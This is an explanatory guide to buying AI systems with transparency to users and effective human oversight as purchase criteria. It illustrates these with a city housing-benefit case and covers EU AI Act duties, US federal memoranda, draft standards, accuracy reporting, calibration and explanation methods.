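# Transparency to users and human oversight as criteria for buying AI systems

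## What does it mean to buy an AI system for its transparency and human oversight?

Procurement is the formal process an organisation uses to specify, select, contract for and accept a product or service. Public authorities, hospitals, banks and employers use it to obtain AI systems, which are software that turns data into predictions, recommendations, decisions or text. When a system influences decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, buyers increasingly consider more than price, accuracy and security. They ask for transparency to users, which means giving staff the information they need to interpret an output and use it appropriately. They also ask for human oversight, which means arrangements that let people notice when the system is wrong or unsafe and act in time.

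Suppose a city receives 400 applications for housing benefit each working day, and eight caseworkers decide them. The city wants to buy a system that reads every application and recommends whether to approve, refuse or investigate it. A caseworker sees the recommendation and makes the decision. The city is the buyer, and the company that sells the system is the supplier. The caseworkers are the users. They are also the overseers, since the city relies on them to catch the system's mistakes, though a larger organisation might give that job to separate staff. The applicants are the affected persons because the system's errors can affect them, even though they don't use it. EU law calls the supplier a "provider" and the organisation using the system a "deployer".

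### The two properties

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains a usable definition of transparency to users. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems (the category with the strictest product requirements) to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose the caseworker's screen shows "investigate". The reason could be a missing payslip, two conflicting income figures, or a resemblance to past fraud cases, and each calls for a different next step. The caseworker needs to know which reason applies to use the output well, but she does not need to see the model's code. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, goes somewhat further and calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works.

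*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law for its working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, a caseworker who confirms every recommendation with a click adds nothing, even if the city's process chart shows a person at the final step.

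Human oversight depends on transparency, because people cannot correct an error they cannot see. But a system can be transparent without allowing oversight, for example if it shows a caseworker its reasons but gives them no way to overrule its decision.

Overseers can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance means following an output when it is wrong, as when the system misreads a rent figure and recommends refusal, and the caseworker refuses. Under-reliance means rejecting an output when it is right, as when a caseworker who has stopped trusting the system overrules a sound approval. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated outputs over contrary information or one's own checks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a description of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".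 It is one of several causes of over-reliance. A caseworker with no time to open the file will also follow wrong recommendations, even if she distrusts the system. Buyers should distinguish between these two causes, because a better screen may help against automation bias but will do little about a lack of time.

### Transparent to whom?

A supplier's promise of a "transparent" system is vague on its own. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, argue that transparency is a relation between a system and a person in a particular role. In their view, a system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure makes it possible to answer the questions that person's rights and duties give them reason to ask. They developed this account using the case of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before integrating it. A rejected candidate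 wants to know why they were rejected, a recruiter how the scores came about, and an auditor whether all candidates got equal treatment.

The housing-benefit system has a similar set of questioners:

- The caseworker needs to know what lies behind this recommendation and how far to trust it.
- The applicant needs to know why the city refused, and how to contest the refusal.
- An auditor needs records of thousands of decisions, to see whether the city treated similar applicants alike.
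- The public needs to know that the city uses such a system at all, and for what.

One document will not serve all four audiences, and EU law also treats them separately. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which the guide *Transparency Obligations* quotes, distinguishes informing deployers about a system's capabilities and limitations from informing affected people about their rights. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that regulators have the power to request information and that the public can consult a register of high-risk systems.

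Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the person can understand the answer. That is half of what matters to a buyer, since a caseworker has to understand the answer while deciding a case. Their point is still useful before any discussion of screen design, because a friendlier explanation cannot help if the system does not hold the relevant information or does not use it in the way the question assumes.

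Buyers who don't specify whom an AI system should be transparent to will probably get transparency designed for engineers. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build such systems or put them into products, and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey distinguished features that people see while using a system, such as plain-language explanations, confidence indicators and source citations, from features that support governance, such as independent audits and information about training data. Respondents were describing generative AI tools in general, and most of the users came from an online research panel, so buyers cannot assume that the figures apply to benefit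 offices. The figures do suggest that the market serves builders better than users when buyers don't specify an audience.

### Why the purchase is the moment to ask

Public bodies buy most of the AI they use. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Brookings, counted more than 3,600 AI uses in US federal agencies' 2025 inventories. Agencies stated who had developed the system for only about 1,600 of them. Of those in full deployment, 72% involved contractors and 28% were built entirely in-house. Cities depend on suppliers even more. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

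For most public bodies, the supplier decides what the screen shows, what the log records and what the override button does. The supplier also knows far more about the system than the buyer does, and suppliers withhold some of this information. In interviews with Johnson and colleagues, city staff described companies that cited intellectual property when asked for basic facts, or declined to break accuracy figures down by demographic group. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to legal risk, competitive pressure, uncertainty about how readers will interpret an answer, and weak incentives to give a detailed one. Buyers also often cannot judge the information they receive. One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for an R-squared value, a statistic for how closely a model fits the data, and then did not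 know whether the answer was good.

The buyer's position gets worse after the contract is signed. The cities in that study had to sign contracts before they could get access to systems behind suppliers' paywalls, and they often did not renegotiate. Three employees regretted terms they had agreed to after harms appeared in use. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a buyer can repair from outside. It used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to try six ways of adjusting the scores of a system that predicts which students will drop out, under the restriction that nobody could inspect or change the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. The study concerns fairness and simulated the contract restrictions at a single college, but the problem is much the same for transparency,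 because a city that can change only the outputs cannot add reasons that the supplier never designed the system to record.

A buyer's leverage before signing depends on whether it can refuse to buy. One IT director in the interviews worked in a city whose policy required an AI review. When a supplier told her that basic performance information was "proprietary", she stopped the purchase. In other cities, reviewers lacked the authority to do this, and purchases went ahead even though the suppliers had not met the city's standards.

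Public bodies also acquire much of their AI without any competition between suppliers. Employees sign up for free tools or buy cheap ones with a purchasing card, and cities join contracts that other governments have negotiated. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Insights on AI adoption*, the public sector currently buys mostly off-the-shelf licences for office productivity tools. The Partnership's *Ways to buy AI* notes that suppliers sometimes add AI to a service already under contract. Conditions in a tender, the formal invitation to bid, do not apply in any of these cases. Three of the seven cities had therefore set up AI reviews outside the formal purchasing process, and these could also cover free and low-cost tools.

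### From needs assessment to operation

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) divide a purchase into six stages and list what a buyer can ask at each stage about how people work with the system. They derived the scheme from the literature and have not yet tried it on real purchases. Dividing a purchase into stages like these is conventional. IEEE 3119, the IEEE Standards Association's standard for buying AI, uses a slightly different list that starts with defining the problem. The table applies the six stages to the city's purchase.

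| Stage | What the buyer can demand or check | In the housing-benefit purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Which decisions must stay with people, and where they will need explanations | The city decides that only a caseworker may refuse an application, and measures how long a careful reading of a file takes |
| Specification | Explanations, means of overruling the system, records | Each recommendation must come with the facts behind it, and the log must hold both the recommendation and the decision |
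| Evaluation of bids | Demonstrations and prototypes | Caseworkers try each bidder's system on the same sample applications |
| Contract | Binding duties on explanations, logs and model updates | The supplier must announce changes to the model and let the city test again |
| Acceptance test | Realistic scenarios with representative users | Caseworkers process test files that include seeded errors, known mistakes placed there to see whether reviewers catch them |
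| Operation | Audits, monitoring, control of updates | The city tracks how often caseworkers overrule the system, and in which kinds of case |

Each stage of a purchase limits the ones after it. Several of the 13 AI purchases reviewed in depth for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, illustrate this. The Defense Department first funded Maven, a programme now run by a geospatial intelligence agency, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed. A team at the federal disaster agency, pressed by deadlines, used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one, so it could not require the supplier to test the system after award. Officials at the Department of Veterans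 Affairs had too few technical experts and struggled to set effective criteria for comparing bids on a system that supports benefit decisions. These cases show how such failures happen, but not how often, because the 13 purchases are not a representative sample.

The needs assessment looks like the least technical stage and is probably the easiest to rush. It is also the only point at which the city can still conclude that a recommendation system does not suit the task, or that the city has too few people to supervise one.

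### Three kinds of purchase condition

A buyer can attach its demands to the purchase in three ways, with different consequences for a supplier that falls short.

A mandatory requirement is a minimum that every bid must meet. The city might require that a caseworker can overrule any recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues give a similar example clause for public case-handling systems. The city would reject any bid that lacked either feature, whatever its price.

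An award criterion is a quality on which the buyer scores competing bids. It suits properties that come in degrees, such as how clear the explanations are to the caseworkers who try them. Its weakness is that a bidder can offset a poor score on one criterion with a good score on another. If explanations carry 10 points out of 100 and price carries 40, a supplier whose explanations are useless loses at most 10 points and may recover them all by offering a lower price. Anything the city cannot do without therefore belongs among the mandatory requirements, and the city can use award criteria to reward bids that exceed the minimum.

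An acceptance condition sets what the delivered system must show before the buyer accepts it. Bids contain promises, and a demonstration runs on cases that the supplier may have chosen. The condition could be that caseworkers, working at normal speed on the city's own test files, catch a stated share of the seeded errors. The buyer has to write the condition into the contract beforehand, along with what happens if the system fails to meet it.

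The same property can appear in all three forms. For example, the city can require an override, give more points for one that takes fewer steps, and accept the system only after caseworkers have used the override successfully on test files.

### The buyer's own share

Even a well-drafted contract binds only the supplier, who controls only part of what makes oversight work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates four conditions that Sterz and colleagues argue an overseer must meet to be effective. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk and deal with it, be in control of their own actions (someone exhausted is not), and want to do the job properly.

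The supplier can contribute much to the first two through override functions, explanations and warnings, but the city has to supply the authority to depart from a recommendation and the knowledge of benefit law. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, for example because a stop button is broken or because nobody in the workplace acts on what the overseer decides. If supervisors routinely reverse caseworkers who overrule the system, the override button is a pseudo-option too, even though it works as specified. Attention and motivation depend even more on the employer, above all on workload, but also on whether the office measures its staff by speed.

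If the city's eight caseworkers share 400 applications a day, each has 50. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that leaves nine minutes per application, with no allowance for breaks, phone calls or meetings. If reading a file carefully takes 20 minutes, a caseworker can check at most 22 of the 50 and has to accept the system's recommendation on the rest. The city could hire more staff, let caseworkers pass simple approvals quickly and spend their time on proposed refusals, or decide that the system should not give a recommendation on every application. If it instead cuts two of the eight posts to pay for the system, the time per application falls to under seven minutes.

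## What do laws and official rules require of buyers and suppliers?

In the European Union, the AI Act makes suppliers responsible for a system's design and buyers responsible for how their staff use it, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, federal rules already apply, but only to federal agencies, which pass the requirements on to suppliers through contracts. Buyers who sign now need to know which protections the law provides and which they have to write into the contract.

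### Which systems the EU rules cover

The Act's main duties on transparency to users and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and public authorities' decisions on essential benefits. A system that recommends who gets housing benefit is therefore high-risk by default, but its supplier can try to claim an exception. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the conditions in Article 6. A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. The exception never covers systems that profile people. A system that judges applicants' finances and their resemblance to past fraud cases almost certainly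 profiles them, so the city's supplier would have a weak case for an exception.

However, the supplier makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning and register the system. National authorities can ask for the documentation, but Article 6 gives buyers no right to do so. Outside checks are also rare for systems that suppliers do classify as high-risk. Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that most systems in Annex III need no external audit before use, and that their developers assess whether they meet the requirements.

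The city should therefore ask every bidder to state in writing how it classifies its product, and compare the answer with the bidder's sales materials. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's "promotional or sales materials and statements", so a supplier that advertises a tool for deciding benefit claims will struggle to argue that it is only a clerical aid.

### What the supplier owes and what the buyer owes

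The table sets out how the Act divides the work for a high-risk system.

| Matter | Supplier ("provider") | Buyer ("deployer") |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding outputs | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Use the system in accordance with those instructions (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
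| Input data | Specify what data the system needs, when appropriate (Article 13) | Make sure that the data it controls is relevant and representative (Article 26) |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls (Articles 12 and 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Faults in use | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules (Article 20) | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use where necessary (Article 26) |
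| Staff knowledge | Support its staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Support its staff's AI literacy (Article 4) |

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the supplier has tested and the buyer can expect, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, the foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs. Some of the items buyers most want are conditional. The supplier must describe how the system can help explain its outputs "where applicable", and must report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". US city staff told Johnson and colleagues that companies had declined to give them performance figures by group. A European supplier could argue that such a breakdown is not appropriate for its product, and the buyer would have to take the dispute to a regulator. It is simpler to make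 the breakdown a mandatory requirement in the tender.

Under Article 14, people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The supplier can meet the article by building measures into the product, specifying measures for the buyer to carry out, or both. Measures left to the buyer can be expensive. Suppose a city buys a system whose instructions require a caseworker to read the whole file before any refusal, and the system recommends refusing 120 of the day's 400 applications. At 20 minutes per file, reading them takes 40 hours. The city's eight caseworkers have 60 hours between them, which leaves a little over four minutes for each of the other 280 applications. Under Article 26, the city can organise its own staff but must still carry out the measures the supplier specified. Buyers should therefore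 read the draft instructions before choosing a bidder and include staff time in the price comparison.

Article 26 also gives a city duties that it cannot hand to anyone else. If the city has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It therefore needs a way to decide 400 applications a day without the system. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it.

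Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI systems at every risk level. It used to require suppliers and buyers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it, and under the amended text they do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The amendment did not change the stricter rule in Article 26. A city that offers its caseworkers a voluntary online course may satisfy Article 4 but would still breach Article 26, once that article applies, if the people it assigns to oversight lack the competence for it.

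A buyer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25 this happens when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case can easily happen by accident. If a city already has a general office assistant and a manager starts asking it which benefit claims to refuse, the city has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must normally help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Buyers of office tools should check the licence terms for this restriction.

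### Information for the buyer and notices to the public

Articles 13 and 50 both concern transparency, and people often confuse them. Article 13 is for buyers of high-risk systems, while Article 50 is for people who interact with AI or encounter its output, whether or not the system is high-risk. Under Article 50, suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, and those that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it.

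Article 50 covers a chatbot that the city puts on its website to answer questions about housing benefit, but the article doesn't help a caseworker understand why the system recommended "investigate". A supplier that answers a tender question about transparency by pointing to its chatbot label hasn't shown that caseworkers can understand the system's recommendations.

Applicants get their notice under a different rule, Article 26, which requires organisations that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people to tell those people they are using it. The city must therefore notify applicants even though a caseworker takes the final decision. The notice does not have to reveal how the supplier balanced different kinds of error. Napolitano objects that people have no right to know in advance which idea of fairness a provider chose or what level of bias it considered acceptable.

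### When the EU rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them a few days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, recruitment, credit and education
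- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The delay covers Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27, but Article 4 already applies, and most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Suppliers whose generative systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

Article 111 also limits how the rules apply to older systems. If a supplier placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before the new rules start, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Banks and private employers have no such deadline, so an older recruitment tool whose design stays the same could remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

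The start date depends on when the supplier brought the system to the EU market, not on when the buyer signed the contract. A city that signs in early 2028 could still receive a system that counts as old.

### What this means for a contract signed today

Suppose the city signs a four-year contract in December 2026 and the system goes live the following summer. The system will already be in use when the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. If its design stays much the same, neither the supplier nor the city has to meet Articles 13, 14 and 26 until August 2030, four months before the contract ends. Until then, the city's right to usable instructions, proper logs and a working override would depend almost entirely on the contract.

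The city can close this gap by writing the supplier's duties under Articles 12, 13 and 14 into the contract, effective from the first day of use. The contract should also cover design changes. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the supplier's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An old system may never have had such an assessment, so the parties could disagree about whether a change is significant. The contract can require the supplier to announce every model update, say whether it brings the system under the Act, and pay for compliance if it does.

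The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rely solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a city benefits office. If caseworkers follow nearly every recommendation without looking further, the restrictions may still apply even though a person takes the last step.

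### The European standards

The Act states goals in general terms. For example, it requires "effective" oversight but contains no test of effectiveness. European standards are supposed to supply this detail. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including human oversight and transparency.

Work on the standards is late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the Omnibus cites the missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, which a standard must do to have legal effect. That standard, EN 18286, covers suppliers' internal quality management procedures, so conformity with it does not ensure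 that a caseworker can understand what the system shows on screen.

Of the two drafts that bear directly on transparency and oversight, prEN 18229-2 is the one on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, without reference to any particular sector. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed it as still under development in July 2026.

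The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further along. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British version, came out on 30 July 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German version, came out on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October. The table of contents that DIN published lists three categories of oversight measure: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also has headings for reaction time, overload of the overseer, testing for automation bias, and limits on the risk that may remain when the supplier leaves a measure to the buyer. If the final text keeps these clauses, a city with nine minutes per application could ask a bidder how much time the supplier assumed and how it tested that assumption.

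The final text may stay close to the draft. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their AI standards. If the public enquiry ends well, they can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version, so objections from users or public buyers may not affect the first edition. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

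Once the Official Journal lists a standard, a supplier that follows it has a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and the European Commission explains that they bear the burden of disproving this. Buyers get a common list of requirements to cite in a tender and check bidders' evidence against. An annex to each listed standard will show which clause covers which part of the Act.

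Even if the system met a harmonised standard, the city would still have its own duties under Article 26, and it would not know from this whether the system works with its files and staff. A clause that only demands "compliance with harmonised standards" has almost nothing to refer to today. Until the oversight standard is final, a buyer can use requirements from the draft if the contract copies them out or names the exact edition.

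### US federal agencies

The US government has no counterpart to the AI Act. Its main rules are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest part concerns high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Decisions about critical federal benefits are among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to put seven minimum practices in place for such systems:

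- test the system before deployment
- complete an AI impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any adverse effects
- train the people who operate it and assess their competence
- provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability
- offer affected people human review and a way to appeal
- consult users and the public, and take their feedback into account

An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system for that purpose, but there are two exceptions to the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people choose whether to take part where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system after finding in writing that they would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede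 critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Both exceptions have sensible uses, and an agency needs pilots to learn how a system behaves. But a pilot that recommends refusing real applications affects the people who applied, and suppliers have an interest in calling an early sale a pilot.

The agency is responsible for all of these practices, but it needs the supplier's help to carry out several of them. The companion memorandum, M-25-22, addresses this through rules on purchasing. It applies to solicitations issued since October 2025 and to renewals of older contracts. When an agency expects to buy high-impact AI, it must say so in the solicitation and include contract terms that let it meet the minimum practices, such as terms on continued testing and monitoring. Suppliers may not use the agency's non-public data to train publicly available AI without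 explicit consent. Contracts should also protect the agency against lock-in and require notice before the supplier adds new AI features. M-25-22 doesn't cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

M-26-04, from December 2025, covers purchases of large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. It carries out a presidential order that federal models be truthful and ideologically neutral, largely by having agencies ask suppliers for information. At a minimum, suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report unsatisfactory outputs. Where a use calls for more, agencies can seek enhanced disclosures about training and system-level instructions, evaluation results, the controls available to the agency, and changes made by third parties. Agencies are not supposed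 to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights.

The minimum package overlaps with the EU's instructions for use but is weaker for a benefits office. A model card may report scores on general benchmarks, while Article 13 requires suppliers to state the accuracy a buyer can expect for the intended purpose. An agency that wants to know how often a model misreads a payslip has to request that figure separately or run its own test.

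In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs the government's shared purchasing contracts, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft covered suppliers' use of government data, disclosure of the AI they use, and the preference for American systems. A draft clause binds suppliers only once it is part of a contract, so agencies and suppliers have to check the wording of their own agreements.

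### Canada, the United Kingdom and banking

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is closer to the housing-benefit case than any of the US memoranda. It covers federal administrative decisions that a system makes or supports, and its requirements depend on which of four impact levels the system is assessed at. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A department that licenses commercial software must keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires this, which gives the department a reason to refuse a supplier who claims that everything is proprietary.

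The United Kingdom relies more on publication. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public, following the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. These records are mainly for the public, but a buyer can use them to see what another department learned about the same product. The government's *AI Playbook* recommends meaningful human control at the right stages.

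A bank's legal duty to explain credit decisions to applicants can force its suppliers to be transparent. Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A bank therefore can't safely buy a scoring model that gives no reasons for its scores, however accurate they are. The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, but according to Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26, banks are treated as meeting the Act's monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law.

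### Which instruments bind

A tender can cite any of these texts, but their legal force varies widely. A buyer can make an advisory text binding on its supplier by writing the relevant passages into the contract.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, backed by fines, although each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined | Providers and deployers, from the dates above |
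| Harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity for those who follow them | Nobody, unless a contract says so |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | None while they are drafts | Nobody, unless a contract says so |
| M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Binding instructions within the US government, which outsiders cannot enforce in court | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
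| Draft General Services Administration clause | None as a draft | Suppliers whose contracts include it |
| Canada's directive | Binding government policy | Federal departments |
| UK recording standard | Mandatory as government policy | Central departments and some public bodies, but not local councils |
| UK *AI Playbook* | Advice | Nobody |
| Regulation B | Law | US lenders |

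## What should a system tell the people who use it?

A caseworker handling an application needs a few facts about that case quickly. The managers who choose the system need to know its limits and track record months earlier, and an auditor may have to reconstruct a single decision a year later. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 12792, gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary for these needs. It sorts information into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets behind them. Most of what users need is at the system level, where CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the European edition with identical text, lists items including intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, logging and performance.

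The standard classifies information but does not set a minimum for disclosure. It states that some items will not suit every system, that releasing proprietary code may be inappropriate, and that an organisation can weigh the drawbacks of each disclosure against its benefits. A supplier could therefore follow ISO/IEC 12792 and still leave out its error rate for self-employed applicants. The city has to choose items from the list and specify who gets each one and when, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend for explanations.

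### Purpose, accuracy and known failures

Managers need a statement of the system's intended purpose before they buy it, and again whenever somebody proposes a new use. "Supports benefit administration" is inadequate because it rules nothing out. A useful statement would be "The system recommends a first decision on new applications from tenants. The city must not use it to recover overpayments, review existing claims or rank caseworkers." Caseworkers should learn these exclusions in training, since they will be the ones tempted to try the system on an unusual case.

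A supplier that builds on another company's general-purpose model may itself lack some of the facts. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a bank's software and compliance teams in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They warn that gaps in what the model's developer discloses can keep the supplier from showing that it complies with the law, and can make it hard for the buyer to supervise the system. Under ISO/IEC 12792, the supplier can refer to the developer's documentation for the model but gives its own list of recommended and precluded uses for the finished product. A link to the developer's general usage policy doesn't replace that list.

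The city needs accuracy figures before it chooses a bidder, and caseworkers need a short version before they start. An overall figure such as "95% accurate" can hide where the errors fall. Suppose the system is right on 380 of the day's 400 applications, and all 20 errors are among the 120 it recommends refusing. One recommended refusal in six is then wrong. Even a useless system can have high overall accuracy. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, left overall accuracy out of their study of 32,581 loan applications because 78% of the borrowers had repaid, so a model that always predicted repayment would be 78% accurate. Their new model ranked borrowers better than any single model they tried, but out of 1,422 defaults it missed only six fewer than a well-tuned older method. Buyers should ask for results as numbers of cases, separately for each kind of recommendation.

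They should also ask for results by group. A system that does well on salaried employees may do badly on people with irregular earnings or foreign documents, and the average won't show this if those groups are small. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from a European medical society, asks developers to report performance for relevant subgroups, look actively for gaps and say where predictions are less reliable. The results should include the size of each group, because 90% accuracy among 20 applicants is weak evidence.

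Caseworkers need to be told when a known failure condition applies to the file they are reviewing. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite the example of a model for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade. The benefits office will have its own failure conditions, such as a payslip photographed in poor light or a handwritten tenancy agreement. The manual should list them all, and the screen should show a warning only when the file contains one. A line reading "AI can make mistakes" under every recommendation is inadequate because it gives the caseworker no reason to check one file more carefully than another.

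### Stated confidence and calibration

Many systems attach a confidence figure to each output, which could help a caseworker decide how much checking that output needs. The figure is only useful if the system is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 90% confident are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose experienced staff carefully re-decide 200 applications on which the system was 90% confident, and find that 150 of its recommendations were correct. That is 75%, or 15 points below the stated confidence. A caseworker who trusted the 90% figure would expect 20 errors and get 50. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error for a sample of 200 is about six points either way. With a sample of 20, the margin would be about 19 points, and the city could conclude very little.

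The city should repeat the check at several confidence levels and for different groups of applicants, because errors can cancel out in an average, for example if the system is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. Good calibration alone isn't sufficient. A system that was right three times out of four and marked every recommendation "75%" would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help anyone choose which files to read. Conversely, Pratama and Tseng's model ranked borrowers well but missed the calibration threshold they had set for it.

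A label such as "high confidence" is inadequate without supporting figures, and a percentage is inadequate without a stated meaning. The percentage could be the chance that the recommendation is right, the chance that the software read the payslip correctly, or the applicant's resemblance to past fraud cases. The supplier should specify which it is and on whose applications it measured calibration, because figures from another city may not hold locally.

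### Reasons and sources

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. A caseworker can judge whether a reason sounds right, but she usually can't tell whether the system used it. Researchers disagree about whether explanations make people less likely to follow wrong outputs, but an unfaithful explanation can lead a caseworker to check the wrong thing. Suppliers offer several kinds of explanation, and each can be unfaithful in a different way.

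**Feature attributions** give every factor a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. Two methods are common. SHAP estimates how much each factor contributes by comparing outputs across many combinations of factors. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that such methods approximate a system's outputs and do not describe how it reasons. When Pratama and Tseng applied both methods to their credit model, the two largely agreed on the ten most important factors but not on their order. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that adding up separate effects also leaves out combinations. If a high rent matters to the system only when income is low, a list with one number for rent and one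 for income cannot show this.

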